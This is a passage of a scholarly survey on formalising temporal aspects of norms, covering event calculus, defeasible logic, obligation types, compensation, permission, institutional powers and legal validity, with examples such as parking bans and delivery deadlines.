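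The immediate start is harder to get from the standard axioms. One way to avoid them is to derive the effect directly from the event, without `initiates`. Akinkunmi and Babalola write such a rule for a university where academics may supervise students three years after earning a doctorate. It combines a past event with a present state, requiring that the academic earned the doctorate at T − 1096, counting in days, and that the student is enrolled at T. As written, the rule lets academics supervise for only one day, because the next day the doctorate is 1,097 days old. The rule should require the doctorate to be at least 1,096 days old.

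Hashmi and colleagues raise a further problem that affects the rain ban. If a fluent already holds, a second event that would initiate it has no effect. Suppose it rains from 14:00 to 14:20 and again from 14:30 to 15:00. In a simple event-calculus program, the start of each shower initiates the ban, and a timer terminates it 15 minutes after each shower ends. The first timer therefore ends the ban at 14:35, during the second shower. In Hashmi and colleagues' notation, each obligation includes its start time, so the bans starting at 14:00 and 14:30 are different fluents, and the first timer ends only the first ban.

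Since N cannot be negative, no duty can start before its trigger. Hashmi and colleagues explicitly set retroactive norms aside.

### Time-stamped rules

The time-stamped version of the 48-hour rule follows a format from *Temporalised Normative Positions in Defeasible Logic* (2005), by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor. Akinkunmi and Babalola summarise the format as

condition : t ⇒ effect : t ± k

If the condition holds at t, the effect holds k units before or after t. Akinkunmi and Babalola object that two time points are too few, because conditions usually have a beginning and an end, and a duty may depend on either one. The sweeping rule depends on the end of the snow. In another of their examples, an agent must act 10 minutes before the scheduled end of an event.

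The objection has less force against the rain ban than one might expect. Counting in minutes, one can write a rule for each k from 0 to 15:

raining : t ⇒ forbidden(park) : t + k

Each minute of rain then forbids parking during that minute and the next 15. Rain at 15:20 forbids parking until 15:35, and the rainy minutes together produce a ban from 14:00 to 15:35. The driver who arrives at 15:00 can tell straight away whether parking is allowed, because the rules do not refer to the end of the rain. The rules also work for two showers in quick succession.

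The sweeping rule needs more than one time-stamped condition. The snow stops at t if it is snowing at t and not snowing at t + 1, so both facts must appear on the left of the arrow, each with its own time. Riveret, Rotolo and Governatori use rules of this form in *Interaction between Normative Systems and Cognitive Agents in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*.

Their 2007 paper also anticipates the objection about lasting conditions by eleven years. It calls the pairing of statements with instants unsatisfactory, partly because some rules have conditions that must hold for a certain interval. Riveret and colleagues therefore attach intervals to conditions and distinguish two ways of reading them:

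- The condition holds at every instant of the interval.
- The condition holds at one or more instants of the interval.

For a rule that applies after three hours of continuous snow, the condition must hold at every instant of those hours. For the rain ban, it need hold only at one or more instants, so one rule can replace the sixteen above: parking is forbidden at t if it rained at least once between t − 15 and t. Riveret and colleagues illustrate this weaker reading with an invented tax rule, under which anyone whose income exceeds 90,000 at some time between 1 March and 1 June 2006 pays no tax for the period from 1 January. The exemption begins before the condition can hold, which the delay parameter in the event calculus rules out.

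*Temporal extensions to defeasible logic* (Governatori and Terenziani, 2007) extends the logic to facts that last and to delays between a rule's condition and its conclusion. The 2018 objection therefore applies to the simple format with t and k but not to the later versions of the logic. The ban from 10:00 to 17:00 also has to repeat every day. *Implementing Temporal Defeasible Logic for Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Rubino, Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) presents an implementation that covers such periodic rules.

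A condition on an interval can also make a norm apply too early. Suppose the robot must start sweeping within 5 minutes of the end of any interval throughout which it snows. If it snows from 02:00 to 06:00, it also snows throughout the interval from 03:00 to 04:00, so the robot would have to start sweeping at about 04:00, with two hours of snow still to come. To prevent this, the drafter has to add the condition that it is no longer snowing just after the interval ends. The rain ban does not have this problem, because the bans derived from shorter stretches of rain all fall within the ban for the whole shower.

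Many effects outlast their conditions, and Riveret distinguishes two ways to write this. One is to fix the period in the rule, as with the licence suspended for a year. The other is to use a persistence rule, by which whatever holds at t also holds at t + 1 unless a stronger rule defeats that conclusion. Riveret gives the example of a rule that anyone born at t is alive at t and forever after, which covers the whole future in one conclusion. It is better to conclude only that the person is alive at t and let a persistence rule carry this forward one step at a time, since a death can then stop it. Persistence rules therefore serve the same purpose as inertia in the event calculus.

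### Constraints between the action and the condition

Akinkunmi and Babalola criticise the event calculus for treating actions as instantaneous. A program can represent the start and end of sweeping, but it then has to represent sweeping itself as a fluent, like snow, and they want to keep what the agent does separate from what happens around it. The limitation matters little for their own example, since the robot's duty is only to start, but it matters more if a rule requires the robot to finish the job by a certain time or keep going for as long as something else lasts.

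Their alternative gives both the action and the condition an interval. They represent the condition as a situation, roughly a state of the world over a stretch of time, and a constraint relates the action's interval to the situation's. They build each constraint from a few parts:

- B and E are the beginning and end of an interval, and tdisp(E, 5) is the point 5 units after the end.
- lt, le, eq, ge and gt compare two points ("less than", "less than or equal to" and so on). The first point always belongs to the action and the second to the situation.
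- and, or and not combine the comparisons.

For the sweeping rule, one part of the constraint is le(B, tdisp(E, 5)), which requires the sweeping to begin no later than 5 minutes after the end of the snow. Another part, gt(B, E), requires it to begin after the end of the snow. Joined together, they give

and(gt(B, E), le(B, tdisp(E, 5)))

Akinkunmi and Babalola write the same constraint with a limit of 4 time units. A program checks it by taking the compound apart, replacing each letter with an actual time and comparing the numbers. The rule in words sets only a latest time for the robot, but gt(B, E) adds an earliest time. A robot that starts a minute before the snow stops and sweeps for an hour would fail the constraint, which a drafter may or may not want.

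The notation can express the rain ban in the same way. If "parking" means leaving a car somewhere for a while, the ban covers any parking that satisfies

and(lt(B, tdisp(E, 15)), gt(E, B))

The constraint covers parking that begins earlier than 15 minutes after the rain ends and finishes after the rain begins. It includes a car that arrives at 13:00, before the rain, and stays until 18:00. If "parking" means only the act of pulling in, that driver has done nothing wrong, and the constraint should mention only the beginning of the action. The words "no parking" do not specify which meaning applies, so whoever writes the constraint has to choose.

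Such constraints are easy to get wrong. Akinkunmi and Babalola include a ban on releasing confidential university documents, which covers any act that begins or ends while the condition holds. The same constraint would work badly for parking, because it would not cover a car that arrives before the rain starts and leaves after it stops. Their definition of overlapping intervals is also incomplete. It requires only that one interval begins before the other begins and ends before the other ends, so a meeting from 9:00 to 10:00 would overlap with one from 11:00 to 12:00. The definition also needs gt(E, B), so that the first meeting ends after the second begins.

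Earliest times need as much care as deadlines. Akinkunmi and Babalola rightly point out that if a garage must repair a car by a deadline and the rule sets no earliest time, the record of an old repair can discharge the new duty. Their own version of a tax rule has this defect, because it requires a payment that ends by day 31 of the year but sets no earliest date, so last year's payment would satisfy it. Their rule for teachers sets an earliest time that is too late. The teacher must arrive no later than 10 minutes into the class, but the arrival must also end no earlier than the start of the class, so a teacher who arrives five minutes early is in breach.

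Some of the problems with intervals also depend on how the drafter describes the condition. If the condition is an event, an axiom equates the situation's interval with the event's. When the program treats the snowfall from 02:00 to 06:00 as a single event, E is 06:00, so there is no risk of a deadline at 04:05.

Interval constraints seem best suited to judging actions after the fact, when both intervals are complete, which is largely what Akinkunmi and Babalola want them for. They are harder to apply to the driver who arrives at 15:00, because the constraint refers to the end of the rain, which is not yet known. A program could still get the right answer by reasoning that the rain will end no earlier than now, but the rules that check constraints only compare end points and do not include this step. For a driver deciding whether to park, the time-stamped rule about the past 15 minutes is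 more useful.

### High-level norms and the agent's autonomy

Akinkunmi and Babalola call the ban from 10:00 to 17:00 a low-level norm and the rain ban a high-level norm. One of their reasons for preferring high-level norms is straightforward. Nobody knows in advance when it will rain, so no timetable written beforehand can replace the rain ban. They also argue that low-level norms make agents less autonomous, and this argument is more doubtful. It runs roughly as follows:

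1. A low-level norm specifies an action and a time but not a situation that calls for the action.
2. An agent with only low-level norms therefore cannot work out its duties from events, and somebody else has to tell it what to do and when.
3. An agent that depends on others in this way is less autonomous than one that works out its own duties.
4. Truly autonomous agents must therefore be able to work with high-level norms.

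The step from 1 to 2 fails for the ban from 10:00 to 17:00. A driver's software agent that has this rule needs only a clock to apply it every day, without further instructions. The time of day is a condition like any other, and it is easier to observe than rain. The step works better for one-off instructions, such as "do not park here before 15:35 today", because an agent that receives only these depends on whoever sends them.

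The formalisms that Akinkunmi and Babalola classify as low-level can express more than such instructions. In one of them, from Sadri, Stathis and Toni's *Normative KGP Agents*, a typical result is that an agent may not park in the city centre between 10 and 17. But the agent derives this ban from a general rule in its own knowledge base. The rule applies when it is a working day, the agent has the role of driver and the parking place is in the city centre. Another rule requires a traffic warden who sees a parked car during a shift to issue a fine at the next instant, so this duty depends on seeing the car as well as on the time.

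The same is true of *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017). Its obligations have an action and a deadline, which is why Akinkunmi and Babalola call them low-level, but conditional rules produce them. For example, when someone uses a communications device, a rule initiates an obligation to store the metadata. The label "low-level" fits what these programs derive, but not the norms they derive it from. Akinkunmi and Babalola's own program also starts from general rules and derives what a particular agent must do in a particular situation.

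Premise 3 confuses how a norm is written with who applies it. Suppose a city keeps the rain ban on a central server, which is connected to a rain gauge and messages every car when parking becomes illegal or legal again. The server applies the high-level norm, including its condition. The cars have the same duties as they would if each had its own copy of the rule, but they depend on the server, so a high-level norm somewhere in the system does not make them autonomous. To stop depending on the server, each car would need the rule and a way to detect rain. A car that has the rule but gets its weather reports from the city still depends on the city for facts, though it works out for itself whether parking is legal.

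Riveret divides autonomy into independence in information, planning, goals and control, where control means making one's own decisions. A car that relies on the server's messages has less independence in information, but it can still decide whether to obey the ban and where to park instead. For Riveret, norms suit autonomous agents because an agent can decide to violate them. Sadri and colleagues illustrate that decision with John, who has £600, wants a computer for £500 and receives a parking fine of £150. He cannot afford both. The fine reaches him as a message from outside, but he still decides whether to pay it. If he is socially responsible, he pays the fine and perhaps buys a cheaper hard disk. Otherwise, he buys the computer.

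A narrower version of the claim still holds. An agent that has the general rule can reason about situations that have not happened yet. At 13:50, with rain forecast for 14:00, there is no ban and the server has sent no message. A car that has the rule can work out that a long stay would become illegal and look for a garage, even without a connection to the server. It can also check whether a message from the server is correct. These are good reasons to give agents high-level norms, though they concern foresight and reliability more than autonomy in general.

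Akinkunmi and Babalola acknowledge that low-level norms make it easier to detect contradictions, such as one norm that requires an action and another that prohibits it at around the same time. Suppose a van must park outside a shop at 15:00 every day to make a delivery. This rule conflicts with the rain ban only on days when it rains at 15:00 or in the 15 minutes before, so a program has to work out when each rule applies before it can find the conflict. Akinkunmi and Babalola conclude that programs need a way to convert high-level norms into low-level ones when required. The agents of Sadri and colleagues already do something similar. They derive obligations and prohibitions with times from their general rules, and they reject any set that both requires and prohibits the same action at the same time. If no consistent set exists, the agent keeps its previous social goals.

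## Norm effect: what the agent must do, avoid or keep true

The seller must supply the order within 48 hours after the acknowledgement of payment arrives. To check this, a program needs a specification of what counts as supplying, when it counts, and what the seller owes after missing the deadline.

### What the duty is about

"Supply the order" could mean at least three things:

- The seller must hand the goods to a courier (an action).
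- The customer must have the goods (a state of affairs).
- The seller must see to it that the customer has the goods (a particular agent bringing a state of affairs about).

The choice between them affects whether the seller has complied:

| What happens | Seller hands goods to courier | Customer has goods | Seller sees to it that customer has goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier delivers the goods | Complied | Complied | Complied |
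| The courier loses the goods | Complied | Not complied | Not complied |
| Another seller sends the same goods by mistake | Not complied | Complied | Not complied |
| The seller drives to the customer with the goods | Not complied | Complied | Complied |

Philosophers call a requirement to act an "ought-to-do" and a requirement that something be the case an "ought-to-be". *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that standard deontic logic does not distinguish them, because a letter such as p can stand for either an action or a state. STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that") describes what an agent does by its result. With a STIT operator, a rule can hold a seller responsible for delivery without prescribing a courier.

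In standard STIT logic, an agent sees to it that something is the case only if its choice guarantees the result, whatever anyone else does. By this definition, the seller in the first row has not complied either, because the courier might have lost the goods. People who draft delivery terms probably want a weaker requirement.

*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) also has a weaker kind of duty, which belongs to a particular agent but requires only that something be the case, not that the agent bring it about. Another seller's mistake can therefore discharge the duty. The paper also formalises the principle that an obligation must be violable as ⊗ᵢφ → ◇¬φ, which means that if agent i ought to bring about φ, it must be possible for φ to be false. Without such a principle, an agent could have a duty to bring about something inevitable, such as a logical truth.

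Some norms forbid using a particular action to achieve a particular result, even though the action and the result are each allowed separately. Van Berkel gives the example of insider trading. Traders may use non-public information, and they may make a profit on the stock market, but they may not use the information to make the profit. A program can't detect a violation just by checking that both happened, because a trader might use the information to write an internal report and make money on an unrelated share.

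If a duty concerns an action that takes time, the drafter also has to decide whether the agent must finish the action by the deadline or only start it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) allows both. In its example, a software agent plans the response to an earthquake. When the agent detects poison in the water, it must begin shutting off the water distribution within 2 time units. When it detects an earthquake, it must start and finish blocking the main road within 5 time units, because the road is only blocked once the action ends.

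They apply the same test to prohibitions, where it works less well. Suppose the rules instead forbid the agent to block the road between times 2 and 7. The agent breaks this rule, by their definition, only if it both starts and finishes blocking the road in that period. An agent that starts at 1 and finishes at 4 has blocked the road at time 4 without breaking the rule. If the ban is meant to keep the road open, only the time of completion should matter.

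### One timeline for all the types

Hashmi and colleagues classify obligations by when their content has to be true. Let o be the content of an obligation in force from time n to time m, and let State(k) be the set of everything true at time k. The conditions for a violation are:

- **Punctual** (in force only at n): o is not in State(n).
- **Achievement, non-preemptive**: o is not in State(k) for any k with n ≤ k ≤ m.
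- **Achievement, preemptive**: o is not in State(k) for any k ≤ m.
- **Maintenance**: o is missing from State(k) for at least one k with n ≤ k ≤ m.
- **Perdurant**, with a deadline d between n and m: o is not in State(j) for any j ≤ d.

An achievement obligation requires the content to be true at least once, while a maintenance obligation requires it to be true throughout. The agent can fulfil a preemptive obligation before it comes into force. A perdurant obligation stays in force after the agent has violated it.

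Suppose a telephone company has a duty about its help line. The duty is in force from hour 3 to hour 8, and the line is open only at hours 2 and 6:

```
hour             1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9
line open        -   X   -   -   -   X   -   -   -
duty in force    -   -   X   X   X   X   X   X   -
```

Whether the company has violated its duty depends on the type:

| Type of obligation | Outcome | First known at hour |
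|---|---|---|
| Punctual, in force only at 3 | Violated | 3 |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | Fulfilled | 6 |
| Achievement, preemptive | Fulfilled | 3, because the line was open at 2 |
| Maintenance | Violated | 3 |
| Perdurant, deadline 5, as defined above | Fulfilled | 3, because the line was open at 2 |
| Perdurant, deadline 5, counting only hours from 3 | Violated | 5 |

The two perdurant rows differ because Hashmi and colleagues' condition covers every time up to the deadline, including times before the duty began. This makes every perdurant obligation preemptive, probably by accident, since whether early performance counts is a separate question from whether the duty survives a violation. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) treats the two questions independently, with one operator for maintenance obligations and four for achievement obligations, one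 for each combination of preemptive or not and perdurant or not.

It can become clear early that an achievement obligation has been fulfilled, but not that it has been violated. If the help line had still been closed at hour 6, nobody could have said until hour 8 that the company had violated a non-preemptive achievement obligation. Without a deadline, the company would never definitely have failed. A violation of a maintenance obligation shows up immediately, but nobody can confirm compliance until the end. A maintenance obligation makes sense even without a deadline, as with a duty to keep customers' data confidential forever.

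*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) applies these conditions to traces, the possible sequences of tasks in a business process. A program can then look for a sequence that would violate an obligation before the company runs the process.

In the maintenance row, the definition determines whether the company violated its duty, but not how many times. In Hashmi and colleagues' event-calculus version, each hour with the line closed produces its own violation event, so there are five, at hours 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. A setting in the program can make the first violation end the obligation, leaving only one. If each violation costs £100, the company owes £500 without that setting and £100 with it. Whether a violation should end the obligation depends on the duty. A parking ban should still apply after the first car parks illegally, but a duty to keep a secret has little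 point once the secret is out.

The 48-hour rule creates an achievement obligation, since the seller has to deliver the order only once. The obligation is perdurant if a late seller still has to deliver and non-perdurant if the obligation ends at the deadline.

### Making amends

An agent that has violated an obligation may have to make amends. Hashmi and colleagues represent this with a function, Comp, which assigns each obligation a set of further obligations that compensate for its violation. For example, Comp(supply) might contain only a duty to refund the customer. An obligation is compensable if this set is not empty and every obligation in it is in force at some time. A violated obligation counts as compensated if each obligation in the set is either not violated or itself compensated.

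Because of the last clause, compensation can form a chain. If the seller misses the deadline for the refund but pays the interest due on it, the interest compensates for the late refund and therefore also for the missing order. Hashmi and colleagues note that the clause can be dropped for a stricter notion of compensation.

The definition works for a complete record but can give a wrong result if a program applies it too soon. Suppose the deadline for supplying the order is hour 58, the seller misses it, and the refund is due by hour 100. At hour 59 the seller has not yet violated the duty to refund, so the missing order already counts as compensated, although the customer has received nothing. The event-calculus version avoids this by recording a compensation only when the seller pays the refund while the duty to pay it holds.

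Compensation is easy to confuse with a contrary-to-duty obligation, like Jones's duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming if he stays at home. According to *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), a contrary-to-duty obligation is in force when the opposite of what another norm requires is true, while a compensatory obligation is in force because of a violation. This is why the refund came due far too early in input/output logic, where its only condition was that the seller had not supplied the order. If the drafter writes the refund as compensation, it becomes due only when the seller misses the deadline.

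### Old repairs and new duties

Deadlines cause a problem when the same duty arises more than once. In their 2017 work on governance, King, De Vos and colleagues write obl(a, d) for an obligation to do a before deadline d. Akinkunmi and Babalola object that, under this notation, a garage's old repair could count as meeting a new obligation. Suppose the garage repaired car 17 in March, and the car comes back in June for a repair within four days. A program that looks for any repair before the June deadline finds the one in March. Akinkunmi and Babalola say that preventing this would require deleting the record of each action as soon as it had discharged an obligation.

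A non-preemptive obligation excludes the March repair because only times from n, the car's arrival in June, onwards count. Hashmi and colleagues published this definition four years before the objection. Akinkunmi and Babalola discuss a later version of the classification but mention only achievement and maintenance obligations. Other formalisms have the same restriction. Shams and colleagues count an action only if it occurs after the end of the action that triggered the norm. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) requires the content of an achievement obligation to be true at the time of the trigger or later.

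The objection also seems too strong against King and colleagues. In their semantics, an event discharges an obligation only if it happens while the obligation holds, so the repair in March cannot discharge an obligation that began in June. But they allow a to be a fluent as well, and then the problem arises. If "car 17 is repaired" became true in March and nothing has ended it since, it is still true in June and discharges the new obligation at once. A non-preemptive obligation has the same weakness, because its content is already true at time n. The drafter should require a new repair event or make sure that a new fault ends the fluent.

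Even with events, the start of an obligation does not always show which action fulfils it. Suppose a customer orders a lamp on Monday and an identical one on Tuesday, and the seller supplies one lamp on Wednesday. If the content of both obligations is "supply a lamp", that one lamp fulfils both, because both were in force on Wednesday. Putting the order number into the content avoids this, because the seller then has to supply order 1 and order 2. Shams and colleagues create a separate instance of a norm, with its own deadline, each time its condition occurs, but one action still counts towards every instance whose period includes it.

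Order numbers also make preemptive obligations safer. A seller who trusts a customer may send the goods before the acknowledgement of payment arrives. If the obligation is non-preemptive, the seller has to send them again. If it is a preemptive obligation to supply order 1, the early delivery satisfies it, but delivery of an earlier order does not. Someone who paid this year's tax last December should not have to pay twice either. That payment would satisfy a preemptive obligation to "pay tax", but so would one made ten years ago, because the period has no beginning. The drafter can name the tax year in the content or use one of Akinkunmi and Babalola's time constraints to set an earliest date, say 30 days before the year starts.

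*Proving Regulatory Compliance* defines an obligation by a requirement π, a trigger τ and a deadline δ. To satisfy an achievement obligation, π must be true at some point from the trigger onwards, and δ must not have been true at any earlier point. As written, this includes points before the trigger, so a deadline that has already passed can make a later obligation impossible to satisfy. If the same formula δ marks the garage's deadlines in March and June, the garage cannot satisfy the June obligation however quickly it repairs the car, because δ was already true in March. The condition should cover only deadlines that fall after the trigger.

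*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) runs into trouble with repeated duties for another reason. It defines obligations in terms of violations. An agent has an obligation under a norm to do φ before δ if:

- δ will eventually occur;
- there will be no new violations of the norm before δ;
- if the agent does not see to it that φ before δ, there will be a violation when δ occurs.

The paper acknowledges that the condition about new violations makes this operator behave oddly with deadlines and repeating obligations. Suppose the seller has to supply one order by hour 10 and another by hour 20, and is going to miss the first deadline. There will then be a new violation of the norm before hour 20, so by this definition the seller has no obligation at hour 5 to supply the second order.

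The distinction between preemptive and non-preemptive obligations deals with the garage example as Akinkunmi and Babalola describe it. The more general problem is matching actions to duties, which usually works better by identifying the order, visit or tax year than by relying on dates alone.

### Prohibition

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) equates a prohibition with an obligation not to do the forbidden thing, as Hashmi and colleagues do. In its logic, Fα (α is forbidden) means the same as O∼α (not-α is obligatory).

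When a prohibition covers a period of time, it can be expressed as an obligation to do the opposite only if that obligation is a maintenance obligation. Suppose the telephone company must not open its help line from hour 3 to hour 8. If this were an achievement obligation with the content "the line is closed", one closed hour would be enough to fulfil it, and the company could open the line for the other five. With a maintenance obligation, the company violates the ban at hour 6 on the timeline above, and the violation first becomes known at that same hour. Both *Thou Shalt is not You Will* and *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* connect prohibitions with maintenance obligations.

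### Permission

Akinkunmi and Babalola write permission to do a as ∼pro(a), the negation of a prohibition. Their axioms for conforming to a permission require only that the permission exists. Shams and colleagues leave out permissions, since in their model everything is permitted unless a norm prohibits it.

That is reasonable if the program has all the prohibitions, as Shams and colleagues assume. But suppose a driver's software agent enters a city with only some of its parking rules downloaded, and finds no ban on parking in a certain street. The street may have no ban, or the ban may be among the missing rules. Soldà and colleagues use two kinds of negation to separate these cases. ¬F(park) means only that there is no evidence of a prohibition, whereas ∼F(park) is an explicit permission, which guarantees that parking is not prohibited.

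Explicit permissions can also create exceptions. Suppose a city bans parking in the rain but permits doctors on call to park. If permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, the doctors' permission cannot do anything, because the ban is there. Soldà and colleagues define a defeasible obligation as one that holds unless there is explicit permission to do the opposite:

Oᵈα := ¬P∼α → Oα

P stands for explicit permission. In the parking example, parking is forbidden unless explicitly permitted, so the ban does not bind the doctors.

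Akinkunmi and Babalola's program can contain both norms, but their axiom for violating a prohibition does not check for permissions. So when a doctor parks in the rain, the program derives that the doctor has both conformed to the permission and violated the ban. To prevent this, the drafter would have to add "and the driver is not a doctor on call" to the ban, and a similar condition for every later exception.

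Defining permission by negation causes further problems when norms involve time. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* considers using two temporal logic operators for obligations, G ("at every moment from now on") for maintenance and F ("at some moment from now on") for achievement. A parking ban is then G¬p, and its negation is equivalent to Fp, which means that someone parks at some moment. A permission to park would therefore be false if nobody ever parked. Moreover, a permission to park from 10:00 to 17:00 should cover the whole period, not just one moment in it. The paper leaves open whether an operator suited to achievement obligations is appropriate for this kind of permission.

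"May" also leaves open what else the agent may do. A seller who must supply an order may supply it but may not refuse. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* uses a theory by Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl to describe an agent's position more fully. For any state of affairs q, an agent can bring about q, bring about not-q, or remain passive. The rules either permit or forbid each option, which gives eight combinations. The theory excludes the one in which all three are forbidden, so seven positions remain. The agent may bring about q in four of them, which range from complete freedom to a strict duty. A program has to check all three options to find out which position an agent is in.

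The paper applies the theory to robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares around it. If the areas of two robots do not overlap, a robot may move so that they overlap by one square but not by two or three. These norms are about results, and the program uses them to work out which moves (north, south, east or west) are permissible. The theory describes an agent's options much more fully, but it still defines "may" as the negation of "shall not", so it does not by itself separate an explicit permission from a gap in the rules.

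### Statuses and powers

A definition of norm effect that covers only obligations and prohibitions leaves out many legal rules, such as the former British rule that made anyone born in the UK a citizen.

Akinkunmi and Babalola's version of this rule, a duty on the government to grant citizenship, includes the time constraint eq(E, B), by which the end of the action must coincide with the beginning of the situation. The government must therefore finish granting citizenship at the very moment when the situation of having been born in the UK begins. If an official takes even a day to process the birth, the government has violated the norm, although under the original rule nothing has gone wrong. The timing makes perfect sense for a status, since the baby is a citizen from birth. In the event calculus, one line is enough:

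```
initiates(birthInUK(X), citizen(X), T)
```

The difference affects other norms too, because their conditions often include a status. Suppose another rule entitles every citizen to a passport. If the program records only that the government ought to grant citizenship, it cannot derive that the baby is a citizen, and so cannot derive that she is entitled to a passport.

Other rules confer an institutional power, which is an agent's standing under an institution's rules to create facts or rules there by a recognised act. An example is the rule that academics can supervise students three years after earning a doctorate. Artikis and Sergot's formalism represents such powers with a fluent, pow. Akinkunmi and Babalola quote the rule in that form, but their own formalism has only obligations, prohibitions and the negations of both. The closest they could come to expressing the power is the permission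 ∼pro(supervise).

Suppose an academic signs a form to become a student's supervisor without having the power to do so. Under the original rule, the form has no effect, so the student still has no supervisor, and the academic has not necessarily broken any rule. If the drafter replaces the power with a permission and forbids everyone else to supervise, the academic has violated a norm, but the formalisation does not prevent the signature from taking effect.

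An agent can also have a power without permission to use it. Suppose an employee has the power to accept orders on the seller's behalf, but the seller forbids the employee to accept any order above £10,000. If the employee accepts an order for £12,000, the seller has to supply it, and the employee has broken a rule. If the limit instead applies to the power itself, the acceptance has no effect, and the seller owes the customer nothing. A formalism without powers cannot distinguish these two cases.

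Even some obligations are hard to understand without powers. An institution might oblige its manager to set a delivery deadline for every seller, which is an obligation to create further obligations. *Governing Governance* considers treating such an obligation as a duty to perform a speech act, such as saying "I command you to do X". These words create an obligation to do X only if the speaker has the legal power to impose it, so a manager without that power could not fulfil the duty. Adopting and repealing rules also requires power. An announcement that the 48-hour rule no longer applies changes the rule book only if it comes from someone with the power to repeal the rule.

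## Norm validity: belonging to a body of law at a time

Since validity is membership of a body of norms at a time, the 48-hour rule may be valid in one online marketplace but not in a competing one, and valid this year but not next. Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, in *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications*, represent a legal system at time t as the set of documents that belong to it at t, and the history of the law as a series of such sets. If the marketplace repeals the 48-hour rule on Friday, the rule is in Thursday's set but not in Saturday's.

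People also call a norm valid when they mean that it binds them, that others obey it or that it is just. A program that identifies which norms belong to a body of law needs to distinguish membership from these other properties.

### Membership, binding force, obedience and justice

Much of the confusion goes back to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Chahuán Zedan (2020) points out in *Commenti critici sul concetto di applicabilità* that Kelsen sometimes defined validity as a norm's existence within a legal system and sometimes as its binding force. Kelsen explained both by a chain of authority. A parking by-law is valid because a statute empowers the city to make it, and the statute is valid because the constitution empowers parliament. The chain ends at the first constitution, which no higher law authorises, so Kelsen assumed a "basic norm" to authorise it.

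Moreso (2007) replies that Kelsen was answering two different questions. One is which norms belong to the system, and a recursive definition can answer it. In simplified form:

1. The norms of the first constitution belong to the system.
2. If a norm in the system empowers someone to make norms, the norms they make by using that power also belong to it.

This approach requires no basic norm. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin argued that the first constitution defines the system, so its membership needs no justification. Moreso's other question, whether anyone ought to obey these norms, concerns what people have reason to do, so it cannot be answered by recursion.

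The Danish jurist Alf Ross had objected that a legal duty to obey the law would only repeat what the law already requires, while a moral duty to obey has no place in a description of the law. Bulygin gave binding force a more modest role, replacing the duty to obey with a duty on judges. A norm N1 is applicable to a case C if and only if another norm belonging to the system imposes a duty to apply N1 in C. For example, the 48-hour rule requires the seller to deliver, while a separate norm requires the marketplace's tribunal to decide disputes by that rule. Moreso and Ródenas (2024), in *Legal Validity and Other Properties of Legal Norms*, also distinguish membership from applicability, and treat bindingness as a third property, concerning whether a norm gives people reasons for action.

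In legal theory, a norm has efficacy if people obey it or officials enforce it. A speed limit that every driver ignores can still be part of the law. But Carpentier (2018) writes in *Validity versus Applicability* that many legal systems provide that a norm eventually loses its validity through disuse. In such a system, drivers may ignore the speed limit for years before it stops being law, and a program for that system has to record disuse as one way for a norm to leave it.

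Giovanni Sartor, who co-wrote the 1999 paper on time and norms, later rejected the separation of validity from binding force. Sartor (2006), in *Validity As Bindingness*, argues that to call a norm legally valid just means that one must use it in legal reasoning whenever it is relevant. His main argument is a dilemma:

- If a norm's validity gives no reason to use it, legal reasoners have no need of the concept. They can argue directly from the fact that parliament enacted the norm.
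- If validity does give a reason to use a norm, though one that other reasons can defeat, there must be some way to tell which reasons bear on validity and which on bindingness. Sartor finds no convincing way to do so.

The second half of the dilemma is more convincing for some cases than for others. Sartor discusses laws that order racial discrimination, and it is hard to say whether their injustice counts against their validity or only against using them. Validity and use are easier to separate when dates are at issue. Enactment and repeal determine whether a statute belongs to the body of law, while starting dates and transitional provisions determine which cases judges must decide by it.

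For Sartor, a norm can be binding without being the best one available. Suppose the law taxes high incomes at 40%, but one judge would prefer 20% and another 60%. Both should still apply the 40% rate, because the benefits each expects from a different rate would come only if everyone applied it, and a judge who acted alone would just cause disruption. General acceptance is not enough to make a norm binding either. In Nazi Germany, officials treated Hitler's wishes as the highest law, but Sartor denies that this principle was legally binding. On the membership view, one can say that the principle belonged to German law at the time and that nobody ought to have followed it.

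Membership is the more practical notion for a program, which can compute it from a record of enactments and repeals. To compute validity in Sartor's sense, the program would also need a theory of which norms deserve to be used. Sartor's later work may not use "valid" in the sense of the three-part division.

### Covering a case and having to be used

*Applicability and effectiveness of legal norms* (Moreso and Navarro, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of applicability. A norm is internally applicable to the cases it regulates, so the 48-hour rule is internally applicable to an order once the acknowledgement of payment has arrived. A norm is externally applicable to a case if a judge has a legal duty to apply it, so the 48-hour rule is externally applicable if the marketplace's tribunal must use it to decide a dispute about that order.

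The applicability problem in the three-part division is about when a norm's condition must hold, which makes it different from both of these. Internal applicability is closer to it, because one cannot tell whether a norm covers a case without knowing when its condition must hold.

External applicability mainly concerns officials. Pino (2011) remarks in *L'applicabilità delle norme giuridiche* that it sounds odd to say that a driver who stops at a red light is applying the traffic code. A police officer who fines someone for running the light does apply the code. The seller's software agent does not apply rules in this sense, but it still needs to know which rules a tribunal would have to apply against the seller.

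Navarro (2022) explains in *Presupuestos y consecuencias de la aplicabilidad* that the two kinds of applicability also behave differently under negation. A norm either covers a case or does not, but it is externally inapplicable only when another norm forbids judges to apply it. If one norm requires judges to apply the 48-hour rule and another forbids it, the rule is both externally applicable and externally inapplicable. If no norm deals with the matter, the rule is neither. A program therefore cannot store external applicability as a single yes-or-no value.

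Carpentier draws much the same distinction and shows why it matters for time. If a law punishes murders committed at night more severely, "at night" is part of the norm's condition and determines which murders the law covers. Whether a court may use the law for a murder committed before the law was enacted also concerns time, but it is a question about the court's duties. A formaliser who writes both as limits on the same time variable will mix them up.

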